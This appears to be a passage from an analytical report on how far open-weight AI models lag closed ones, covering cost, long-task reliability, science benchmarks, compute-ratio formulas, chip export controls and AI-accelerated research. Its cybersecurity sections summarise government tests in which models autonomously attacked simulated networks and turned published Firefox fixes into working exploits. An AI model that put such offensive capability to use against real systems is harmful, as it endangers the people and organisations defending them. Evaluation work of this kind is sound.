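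The discount compared with closed models has also shrunk. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies from 2025 that found open-weight models 70 to 90 per cent cheaper than equally capable closed ones. On Artificial Analysis's tests, K3 cost 57 per cent less than Fable 5 and 29 per cent less than GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.ai, but not Moonshot, as the developers whose models offered the best performance for their cost per task.

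Some of the remaining discount comes from waiting. If the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, it falls by a factor of about 1.7 to 2.2 in four months, whoever makes the models. By the time an open-weight model matches a closed one, a smaller, cheaper closed model may have done so too. The buyer then has to compare the open-weight model with that newer model, not with the expensive one that reached the level first.

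## Long multi-step tasks and scientific work

Open-weight models are furthest behind on some tasks that need many correct steps in a row and on some of the hardest scientific tests. In British government tests of hacking ability, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was four months behind the closed frontier on short tasks and almost seven months behind on a simulated attack that would take an expert 20 hours. Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matches the best closed models on graduate-level science questions, but it scores little more than half as much as GPT-6 Astra on scientific tasks in a computer terminal.

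### How small errors build up

If a model gets each step of an n-step task right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result, the model completes the task with probability pⁿ.

| Steps | 99% success per step | 98% success per step | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 98.0% | 1.0 points |
| 10 | 90.4% | 81.7% | 8.7 points |
| 100 | 36.6% | 13.3% | 23.3 points |
| 300 | 4.9% | 0.2% | 4.7 points |

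A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for a model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time. Over 300 steps the gap shrinks again, because both models nearly always fail. Doubling the error rate also halves the length of task a model can complete with 50 per cent success, from 69 steps to 34.

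This can explain a wide score gap on long tasks, but not why open-weight models would be more months behind on them than on short tasks. Suppose developers halve their models' error rates every five months. The weaker model will reach 99 per cent in five months and match the stronger model's old results on tasks of every length. If open-weight models do lag longer on long tasks, they must also be slower to gain some ability that short tasks hardly need, such as planning or noticing that an approach has failed.

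The calculation leaves out recovery from errors. A model that makes mistakes on 2 per cent of steps but repairs half of them does as well as one that makes mistakes on 1 per cent and repairs none. If the first model repairs nine in ten, it completes 82 per cent of 100-step tasks. The calculation also treats all steps as equally hard and all errors as independent. A model that lacks a particular skill may fail at the same step every time, even if it is reliable on the others.

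### Short and long security tasks

Cybersecurity provides the best evidence on task length, because UK AISI gave the same models both short and long tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest tasks are suitable for someone with a technical background and little security experience, and the hardest usually require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

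GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The long test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. Each model made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model at hacking, so V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months.

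UK AISI treats the long test as weaker evidence because there are far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The results also don't show whether a model stopped because it lacked a security skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which looks more like a missing skill than random slips. The institute made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

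The open-weight models were much cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a full attempt at the long test cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

In July, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on the same simulated network. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the average number of steps each model reached. If every step had the same probability p of success and an attempt ended at the first failure, this average would be p + p² + … + p³². The third column below gives the reliability we get by solving for p.

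| Model | Average step reached, of 32 | Implied success rate per step | Implied full completions | Observed full completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 92% | 8% | |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 96% | 25% | 1 in 10 |
| Leading US models | 28.5 | 99.3% | 80% | 6 or 7 in 10 for the strongest |

On this reading, K3 failed about six times as often per step as the leading American models. Observed completions are lower than the calculation implies. That fits TechInformed's point that the later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, although ten attempts are too few to confirm it.

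K3 was also far behind on ExploitBench, the test of turning software flaws into working attacks. It scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24, against an average of 76 for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models achieved the most serious kind of attack on 20 of 41 flaws, while K3 achieved it on none. K3's safeguards never stopped it from trying, so refusals don't explain the difference.

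These tests are weaker evidence about attacks on well-protected organisations, because the simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route deliberately left open for the attacker. UK AISI and CAISI conclude from K3's one completion that the model can autonomously attack small, weakly defended business networks if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

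K3 nevertheless handled long tasks better than the open-weight models before it. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 recovered from failed approaches and kept track of the state of an attack, whereas GLM-5.2 often finished only the early stages. Neither model fully solved any problem in Irregular's hardest set.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August and held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In October, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that it scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

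That lag is longer than some estimates for the older GLM-5.2. CAISI put GLM-5.2's hacking ability level with Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. The gap between the estimates may come from the different tests, but the frontier also jumped in April 2026, when UK AISI saw two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, make some of the largest gains since its testing began. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so its lag puts it at the frontier's level in January or February, before those gains. An open developer can keep the lag short during steady progress and still need longer to match a jump.

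K3.1 Pro came out a week after Epoch's estimate. It scored 74.7 per cent on ExploitBench in Moonshot's own results, as reproduced by IT之家, which is close to the average of the leading American models in the July test. That suggests a lag of three or four months on this one benchmark, if the two setups are comparable. But GPT-6 Astra had already reached 100 per cent on ExploitBench, and it scored 42.4 on ExploitGym, a similar test, compared with 20.7 for K3.1 Pro.

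A lag of six months can still leave defenders little time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment with six releases of the Firefox browser, in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. The lag is roughly the time defenders have to repair their systems after a closed model gains such an ability and before anyone can download a model that has it.

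### Time horizons and long programming tasks

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures task length more directly. It records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, runs models on the same tasks, and fits a curve of each model's success rate against the human time. A model's time horizon is the human time at which its curve crosses 50 per cent.

METR has measured few open-weight models. In spring 2026, the newest Chinese model with a published time horizon was Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025. Its horizon at a 50 per cent success rate was 58 minutes, about the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months older. At an 80 per cent success rate, its horizon was only 15 minutes. With a constant error rate, the 80 per cent horizon would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50 per cent horizon, which gives 19 minutes. This simple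 calculation is fairly close for this model, even though it ignores recovery from errors.

Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of 4.4 months. Closed models' horizons doubled every 5.5 months, so a lag of that size means closed models could do tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). Open-weight models' horizons doubled every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, the horizons would meet after about 11 months. But Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, and the open-weight growth rate comes from too few models to support a reliable forecast.

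Extending the measurements to newer models may not settle the question. The abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on public models.

Results on long programming tests are mixed. In Moonshot's table, K3.1 Pro leads on SWE Marathon, a test of long software projects, with 51.7 per cent against 46.3 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.5 for GPT-6 Astra. On Moonshot's internal test of long programming tasks, it scores 61.2, between Opus 5.5 at 58.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 66.5. But Opus 5.5 scores twice as high as K3.1 Pro on ProgramBench. On Amazon's Ultra Long Horizon test, the best closed model was more than 50 points ahead of the best open-weight one.

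Kimi K3's lead on SWE Marathon may partly reflect the closed models' safeguards, which can pass a request to another model. When Moonshot AI ran the test, Claude Fable 5's safeguards did this on 35 per cent of the tasks, which Moonshot says may have lowered Fable's score. Moonshot also adjusted the test to suit the chips it had. Even so, a model that generally could not sustain long work would be very unlikely to come close to the closed models on two such tests.

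In one Moonshot AI demonstration, K3.1 Pro recovered from a setback while building a simulator of a walking human, a project that took 167 separate assignments and 420 reviews. The simulated person collapsed within seconds at first but walked for 11.2 seconds by the end. When changing the reward failed to improve the arm movements, the model stopped adjusting it and ran experiments on the simulator's physics. Moonshot chose the example, so it shows that K3.1 Pro can change its approach but not how often it does.

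Long tasks also fill a model's context, the text it can take into account at once. Mozilla cites a test in which a model has to find several facts scattered through a million tokens. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89 per cent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro found 41 per cent. A model that loses track of what it read or did hours earlier will make mistakes late in a task, and short tests would not reveal them.

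### Science questions and scientific tasks

In the same table from Moonshot, K3.1 Pro is within two points of the best closed model on two scientific tests and nearly 30 points behind on two others.

| Test | What it measures | K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics | 94.2 | 93.9 | 96.1 |
| BioMysteryBench | Answering biological questions by analysing data | 80.6 | 81.9 | 78.9 |
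| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects, with tools such as search | 70.0 | 67.7 | 57.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | The same questions from the model's own knowledge and reasoning | 51.1 | 59.8 | 53.6 |
| HLE-Diamond | A selection of questions from that exam | 39.4 | 60.9 | 65.8 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific computing tasks in a terminal | 38.1 | 63.3 | 68.1 |
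| ProgramBench | Rebuilding a program from its behaviour | 31.5 | 65.0 | 50.0 |

The near-ties may be weak evidence of who is ahead. All six models in Moonshot's table score between 91.7 and 96.1 on GPQA-Diamond and between 78.9 and 81.9 on BioMysteryBench, including GLM-5.3, which scores only 8.1 on Terminal-Bench-Science.

CAISI found a similar contrast when it tested GLM-5.2. On olympiad questions in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 per cent, against 79.0 for GPT-5.5 and 83.0 for Mythos Preview, each with a standard error of about three points. On three sets of school mathematics competition problems, it scored between 95.5 and 98.6, at most about two points behind the best model. But on PortBench, the private test of rewriting whole programs in another language, it scored 41.7, against 80.1 for Mythos Preview.

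K3.1 Pro beats GPT-6 Astra by 7.5 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but loses to it by 30 points on the scientific version, Terminal-Bench-Science, so an inability to use a terminal can't explain the loss. The result needs some caution because version 0.1 is an early release and Claude Fable 5.1, a leading closed model, scores only 40.0. Safeguards may have held Fable back on biology or chemistry tasks, or it may be weak at this kind of work. Either way, K3.1 Pro trails the two best closed models on this test, but not closed models in general.

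On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), K3.1 Pro has the highest score in Moonshot's table when models can use tools, but it trails both closed models on HLE-Diamond by more than 20 points. All three Chinese models in the table score 12 to 21 points lower on HLE-Diamond than on the full exam without tools, while the three closed models range from 3 points lower to 12 points higher.

GPT-6 Astra's score did not fall on the Diamond questions, which suggests that they aren't simply harder. The selection may leave out questions whose answers are wrong or widely leaked, and contamination could have raised the Chinese models' scores on those questions. This would fit the longer lags on private tests, but the closed models may just be better at the kind of question that remains. The high scores with tools may also be inflated, because the exam is public and a search may turn up its answers.

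ARC-AGI-2 tests reasoning while requiring as little specialist knowledge as possible. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a hidden rule changed them, and the model has to apply the rule to a new grid. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 46 per cent, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63 and GPT-5.5 scored 79. V4-Pro was 33 points behind GPT-5.5 on these puzzles, but only about five points behind on GPQA-Diamond.

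Open-weight models lag by about as much in spatial reasoning as in the long hacking test. Epoch AI asked models about 60 photographs of furniture being assembled. The best score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind.

### Contributions to research

Test scores don't show whether a model can add to what scientists know. The most detailed scientific example from an open-weight developer is a reproduction of earlier work. Moonshot AI had Kimi K3 reproduce the I–Love–Q relations, which link three properties of neutron stars: how hard they are to spin, how easily tides deform them and how much their own rotation flattens them. The relations are useful because they hold almost regardless of what the matter inside the star is like.

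K3 compared more than 20 papers, wrote over 3,000 lines of code and checked more than 300 models of neutron-star matter. It finished in about two hours, while Moonshot estimates the work would take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. It also found inconsistencies in published formulas, which was the closest it came to a new contribution. But the relations were already known, so K3 had a published answer to aim for and check its results against, which it would not have when trying to discover something new.

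Moonshot's other examples are analyses and prototypes. K3 used more than 20 agents to analyse 391 gravitational-wave events and summarise the related literature. In a single 48-hour run, it designed a chip for a very small language model, and the chip worked in simulation. Both would be useful to a research team, but Moonshot doesn't report an unexpected result from either.

Open-weight models have made a more practical contribution to AI research. According to Moonshot AI, late in K3's development an early version of the model did most of the team's work on speeding up kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. In a test that gave each model up to 24 hours to work on four kernel tasks, K3 performed about as well as Fable 5 and clearly better than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Faster kernels are easy to verify because a program can check that the output is correct and measure how long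 the kernel takes to run.

On PostTrainBench, where a model has to improve a smaller language model by training it, K3.1 Pro scored 36.5, while the three closed models in Moonshot's table scored between 41.9 and 44.6. The gap is moderate, and the task resembles part of an AI researcher's job.

Closed models have produced clear cases of original findings in software security. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports Anthropic's statement that Claude Mythos can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Drew Dennison, the technology chief of the security company Semgrep, told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at producing working attacks. He said this before the release of GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro, which are both much better at this than the open-weight models he was comparing with Mythos.

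Counting discoveries would be a poor way to measure the lag. A discovery depends on who uses the model, which problem they choose and how much they spend on attempts. Developers of closed models can also use models they have not released, so their results may overstate what customers could achieve with the best released models. A scientist who runs an open-weight model privately may never report which model helped.

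### What could explain the gaps

Too little reinforcement learning (RL) is the best-supported explanation for the weakness on long tasks. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every gain to more post-training. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench in Moonshot's table, while GLM-5.2 scored 24 in the government test. K3.1 Pro's rise from 32 to 75 on the same benchmark also came almost entirely from post-training. The setups differ, but setup errors are unlikely to explain two such large gains. An open developer with a strong base model can apparently remove much of this kind of weakness within a few months.

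RL has not removed the gap in science, although Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro on hundreds of areas of work. Closed developers may have done more RL on scientific problems. Many scientific tasks are also harder than programming tasks to turn into training exercises, because checking the result may take an expert or an experiment.

A shortage of computing during the task explains less of the gap. On UK AISI's short tasks, the open-weight models matched the same closed models when the token limit rose from 2.5 million to 50 million. GLM-5.2 stalled on the long test even with the same 100 million tokens as its rivals. In Moonshot's table, K3.1 Pro scored far below the best closed models in science, even at its highest reasoning setting.

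However, repeated attempts can make up for low reliability. If K3 completes the 32-step simulation in one attempt out of ten, ten independent attempts have a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one completion. That is about as good as a single attempt by one of the strongest closed models. Repetition works only when someone can recognise the successful attempt and the failures do no harm. It doesn't help a model that fails at the same step every time.

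Weaker knowledge probably matters more in science. On Humanity's Last Exam, K3.1 Pro scores 8.7 points below Opus 5.5 without tools and 2.3 points above it with them, which fits a model that has stored fewer facts but can look them up. In July, thezvi judged that K3's pre-training was further behind the frontier than its post-training, and put K3's size near the bottom of the plausible range for Claude Mythos. A larger closed model could store more of the rare facts that expert questions depend on. The sparse design is a less likely cause of the gap without tools, since extra experts mainly add knowledge.

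Search can't replace all of that knowledge. A researcher has to know enough to think of the right question and to notice when a result looks wrong. This may be why K3.1 Pro does so much worse on scientific terminal tasks than on ordinary ones, although a lack of training on such tasks would have the same effect.

The harness strongly affects some results. Semgrep tested how well models find a common kind of access-control flaw. GLM-5.2 with a plain prompt scored 39 per cent on a measure that combines how many flaws a model finds with how many of its reports are correct. The best Claude model, working in Claude Code, scored 37 per cent. Dennison told SC Media that the choice of harness changed the results more than the choice of model did.

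Kimi K3 depends on its harness more than most models do. Moonshot AI warns that its output quality can become highly unstable if the harness doesn't return all of K3's earlier reasoning at each step, or if a user switches to K3 mid-session. K3 may also make unexpected decisions when instructions are unclear. Both problems would do the most damage in long tasks, and an outside tester with an unsuitable harness could mistake them for a lack of ability.

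But a poor harness can't easily explain the gaps in science, because they appear in Moonshot's own results, and Moonshot could choose a setup that suited its model. HLE-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 also need little or no harness. If weaker knowledge is the main cause, these gaps will take longer to close than the ones that responded to RL, since adding a lot of knowledge usually means pre-training a new, larger model.

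## Why shared efficiency leaves a lag

Better training methods can't close the gap on their own, because closed developers can use them too. If a new method cuts the compute needed to train a model by two-thirds, a developer with ten times as much compute as its rival still has ten times as much effective compute. Efficiency closes the gap only if open developers gain more from it than the leaders do. A simple calculation suggests that a tenfold difference in compute should leave open-weight models about a year behind. Most estimates for 2026 put them only two to eight months behind, and learning from closed models' outputs is probably one of the main reasons the gap is smaller than that.

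### Closed developers use the same methods

Google's technical reports describe Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) and the Gemini 2.5 models (2025) as mixtures of experts. OpenAI used the same design in its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the designs of their leading closed models, so outsiders can't confirm that these are MoE models too. But the method has been public since Google researchers introduced its modern form in 2017, years before DeepSeek was founded.

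The design may help the leaders slightly more than the developers behind them. In Tian and colleagues' formula, the saving from using one expert in 32 rises by about a quarter with every tenfold increase in compute. If that holds for today's largest models, a tenfold gap in compute between two developers would become an almost 13-fold gap in effective compute after both adopted the design.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether other ways of saving compute favour developers who have less of it. Inventing better methods probably doesn't, because the leaders can run more experiments and pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power. OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important innovations, including modern Transformer-based language models and reasoning models. A shortage of chips encourages bold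 ideas, though, and DeepSeek has produced several, including the GRPO method for reinforcement learning.

Developers can copy each other's methods. Anthropic can read Moonshot's papers and study its weights, while Moonshot has to reconstruct Anthropic's methods from much less information. Distillation, by contrast, mainly helps the developer with the weaker model. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but not close it. The evidence is thin. For example, the open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with one-sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training.

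### A formula for the lag

Suppose a closed developer has r times as much compute as an open one, and both increase their compute at the same rate, c. Methods improve at rate a, and the open developer gets each new method d years after the leader. The rates are logarithmic, so compute that grows fourfold a year has c = ln 4, or 1.39. Suppose also that a model's ability depends only on effective compute. If the open developer's compute today counts as 1, the logarithms of the two developers' effective compute after t years are:

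- leader: ln r + (a + c)t
- open developer: a(t − d) + ct

The lag L is how far back in time the leader was at the open developer's present level, so

a(t − d) + ct = ln r + (a + c)(t − L)

which gives

L = (a·d + ln r)/(a + c)

The numerator is the gap in effective compute, and the denominator is how fast the leader covers such a gap. The first row below assumes that methods improve threefold a year, compute grows fourfold a year and methods take three months to spread. Each other row changes one of these assumptions.

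| Assumption | Lag |
|---|---|
| The leader has 10 times the compute | 12 months |
| The leader has 3 times the compute | 7 months |
| Both have the same compute | 1 month |
| Methods spread at once | 11 months |
| The open developer alone has a 2.5-fold efficiency gain | 8 months |
| Both growth rates are twice as high | 7 months |

The difference in compute accounts for 11 of the 12 months of lag in the first row, so copying methods faster would help little at these rates. A 2.5-fold efficiency gain, as large as the one Moonshot reports for Kimi K3 over K2, would help more if only the open developer had it. But closed developers also improved their methods that year, and they can now read how Moonshot designed K3.

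Doubling both growth rates shortens the lag, but the leader still has ten times as much compute as the open developer. The lag is shorter because the leader, growing faster, passed the open developer's present level more recently. A shorter lag is therefore weak evidence that open developers have become more competitive.

### Growth in compute

Current estimates of the growth rates barely change the result. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. If methods improve by a factor of 2.5 to 4 a year, the formula gives a lag of 11 to 15 months for r = 10. Growth in spending understates growth in compute, because newer chips do more computation per dollar.

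The formula also assumes that open developers' compute grows as fast as the leaders'. DeepSeek's pre-training compute grew about threefold in the 16 months between V3 and V4-Pro, or 2.2-fold a year. If the leaders' compute grew fourfold a year, r, the ratio of their compute to DeepSeek's, would rise by about 80 per cent annually, adding almost three months to the lag each year. Moonshot seems to have done better, since K3 used 3.2 times as much compute per token as K2 had a year earlier.

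The leaders can't keep growing this fast indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the past year, more slowly than Anthropic's spending grew. A developer can outgrow the supply only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that investment in AI infrastructure is already close to $1 trillion a year, so expanding supply much faster would require dramatic changes in the economy.

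### How large the compute difference is

For individual training runs, r = 10 is a reasonable estimate, although the figures for closed models are uncertain. Epoch AI lists these estimates of training compute beside each model's score on its capabilities index:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (closed) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 |
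| DeepSeek-R1, updated (open-weight) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 (closed) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶, speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵, speculative | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open-weight) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

GPT-5 used about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. The updated DeepSeek-R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with an eighth of the compute. General progress in methods explains only a small part of that eightfold reduction, because a threefold yearly gain in efficiency amounts to a factor of 1.3 over three months. Compute alone doesn't determine how models rank. xAI's Grok 4 used more than seven times as much as GPT-5 and scored lower.

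The difference may have grown since then. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay from Forecasting AI Futures, speculates that Claude Mythos took around 10²⁷ FLOP to train. That would be about 100 times as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the formula would predict a lag of almost two years. The 10²⁷ figure is a guess based on Anthropic's total chip supply, so it is a poor basis for conclusions about the lag.

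Differences in company budgets are at least as large. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) puts Anthropic's 2025 compute bill at $6.8 billion, citing Epoch's estimates. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion every three months. These comparisons leave out Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose budgets matter more for the open-weight frontier.

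An open developer that skips some experiments can put more of its compute into final training runs. Suppose the leader has ten times the total compute but uses 80 per cent of it for experiments, while the open developer uses 60 per cent. The leader then has only five times as much compute for final training runs (10 × 0.2/0.4), and the formula gives a lag of nine months instead of twelve. But Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so copying has not removed the need for experiments.

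Compute used for reinforcement learning is harder to compare. Closed developers don't publish how much they use, and many estimates of training compute cover mainly pre-training. The true ratio could therefore be well above or below ten for models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose gains came largely from reinforcement learning.

### Chips and export controls

Most leading open developers are Chinese, and US export controls limit the chips they can buy. Huawei, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia, has too little of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this type in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computation from each gigabyte, so its total computing output would be about 200 times Huawei's.

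Chinese memory production is growing, and the 73-fold difference in memory supply should fall to 11-fold by 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte should grow to ninefold by then, so Nvidia would produce about 100 times as much computing power as Huawei. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

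The gap between chipmakers is much larger than the gap between AI developers. Nvidia's chips go to thousands of customers, and Chinese developers have access to some through earlier purchases, rented data centres and smuggling. New exports could quickly change the balance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

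Domestic chips are also harder to use. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for several years. But developers can train on domestic chips at a higher cost, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that some have begun to.

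Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and projects that this will rise to 141,000 by early 2028. OpenAI already had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

Export controls don't limit American open developers, who can have access to enough compute and still lag. Amazon owns some of the world's largest data centres, yet its open-weight Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier in December 2026, further behind than the best Chinese models. A company with plenty of chips still has to assign them to one model and build an experienced team.

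### How quickly methods spread

A major method probably can't spread in much less than three months. Even a developer that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need a new training run, which could take about three months. A developer that first had to reconstruct the method would take longer. DeepSeek-R1 came 130 days after o1-preview, although DeepSeek had probably started work on reasoning before OpenAI's release. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, within seven months.

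Knowing that something is possible can speed up the search for how to do it. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one company makes an advance, then others work out how it was done and close the gap. OpenAI and Anthropic now give competitors new models to study more often, with releases about every 51 days on average in the agentic era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era.

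At the original growth rates, increasing the delay from three months to six adds only 1.3 months to the lag. Secrecy matters more when methods improve faster, because an open developer misses more progress during the delay.

### Why observed lags are shorter

Rearranging the formula gives the compute ratio that would produce an observed lag, assuming the original growth rates and a three-month delay. Dividing ten by that ratio gives the efficiency advantage that open developers would need to have the observed lag if the leaders had ten times their compute.

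| Observed lag | Compute ratio it implies | Extra gain needed if the real ratio is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Kimi K3 on the Progress Index) | 1.4 | 7 times |
| 4 months (average for early 2026, from Epoch AI) | 1.7 | 6 times |
| 6 months (GLM-5.2, from CAISI) | 2.6 | 4 times |
| 8 months (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from CAISI) | 4.0 | 2.5 times |

Distillation could provide a gain of that size if the guess of a several-fold gain is right. But it doesn't have to explain the whole gain, since some of the short lags come from public tests that developers can prepare for. On private benchmarks, the lag is eight to ten months, which implies a ratio of 4 to 6 and leaves only about a twofold gain to explain.

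Progress may also be faster than assumed. The estimate that methods improve threefold a year comes from models released up to 2023. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup began around the time reasoning models appeared. If better methods account for all of it, the predicted lag for r = 10 falls from 12 months to 8, even if open developers have no special advantage.

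Longer safety testing could also explain a large part of the difference. If a leader takes four months from the end of training to release and an open developer takes one, the public lag is three months shorter than the lag between the two development teams.

Together, these explanations more than account for the short lags, so the lags don't refute the argument that compute matters. Closed developers could reduce the benefit of distillation by restricting access, but they couldn't reverse a benefit that comes from generally faster progress.

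### AI that speeds up its developers' research

A leader can also use its models to improve its methods faster, which could widen the gap even if r stays the same. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. The assessment concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

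METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not causing the current acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant. In informal polls, they reported being up to 12 times as productive with it. METR considers this very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and a faster individual does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

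The acceleration is less clear outside Anthropic. METR's main figure of 1.9 times falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI has progressed at 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of Epoch's index, only 17 per cent faster than the 14 points a year Epoch estimates for the frontier since late 2024.

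Faster methods affect the lag differently depending on whether they spread. Suppose total progress doubles while compute still grows fourfold a year. Starting from the formula's original rates, methods would have to improve 36-fold a year instead of threefold (12 × 12/4). The number is so large partly because an index can rise for reasons that a compute equivalent describes badly, such as more training on the kind of task it measures. With r = 10, the formula gives:

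| Pace of progress | Methods spread in 3 months | Methods spread in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 months | 16 months |
| Doubled by better methods | 8 months, or 15 at the original pace | 14 months, or 28 at the original pace |

If methods still take three months to spread, the lag falls by a third, but the gap in ability grows because each month of lag now represents twice as much progress. If secrecy also makes methods take a year to spread, the lag rises from 12 months to 14 and the gap in ability more than doubles.

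Anthropic is trying to lengthen the delay. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR quotes it as saying the details "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that publishing them would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Forecasting AI Futures reports that Anthropic has also withheld the methods behind Claude Mythos, whose gains the company attributes to human researchers.

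If the faster methods never spread, the lag would grow without limit. A leader that moved twice as fast as its followers would gain half a year on them every year. The lag would not start growing immediately, because at first the followers would still be reaching levels that the leader passed at its old pace. If Anthropic sped up in October 2025 and open-weight models were about six months behind, the lag should have started to grow in spring 2026. Most measures show it shrinking that summer, which suggests that open developers sped up too. But some of the evidence for the acceleration comes from models that Anthropic has not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, says that one could still argue from Anthropic's public models alone that its pace had not changed, apart from a jump at Mythos.

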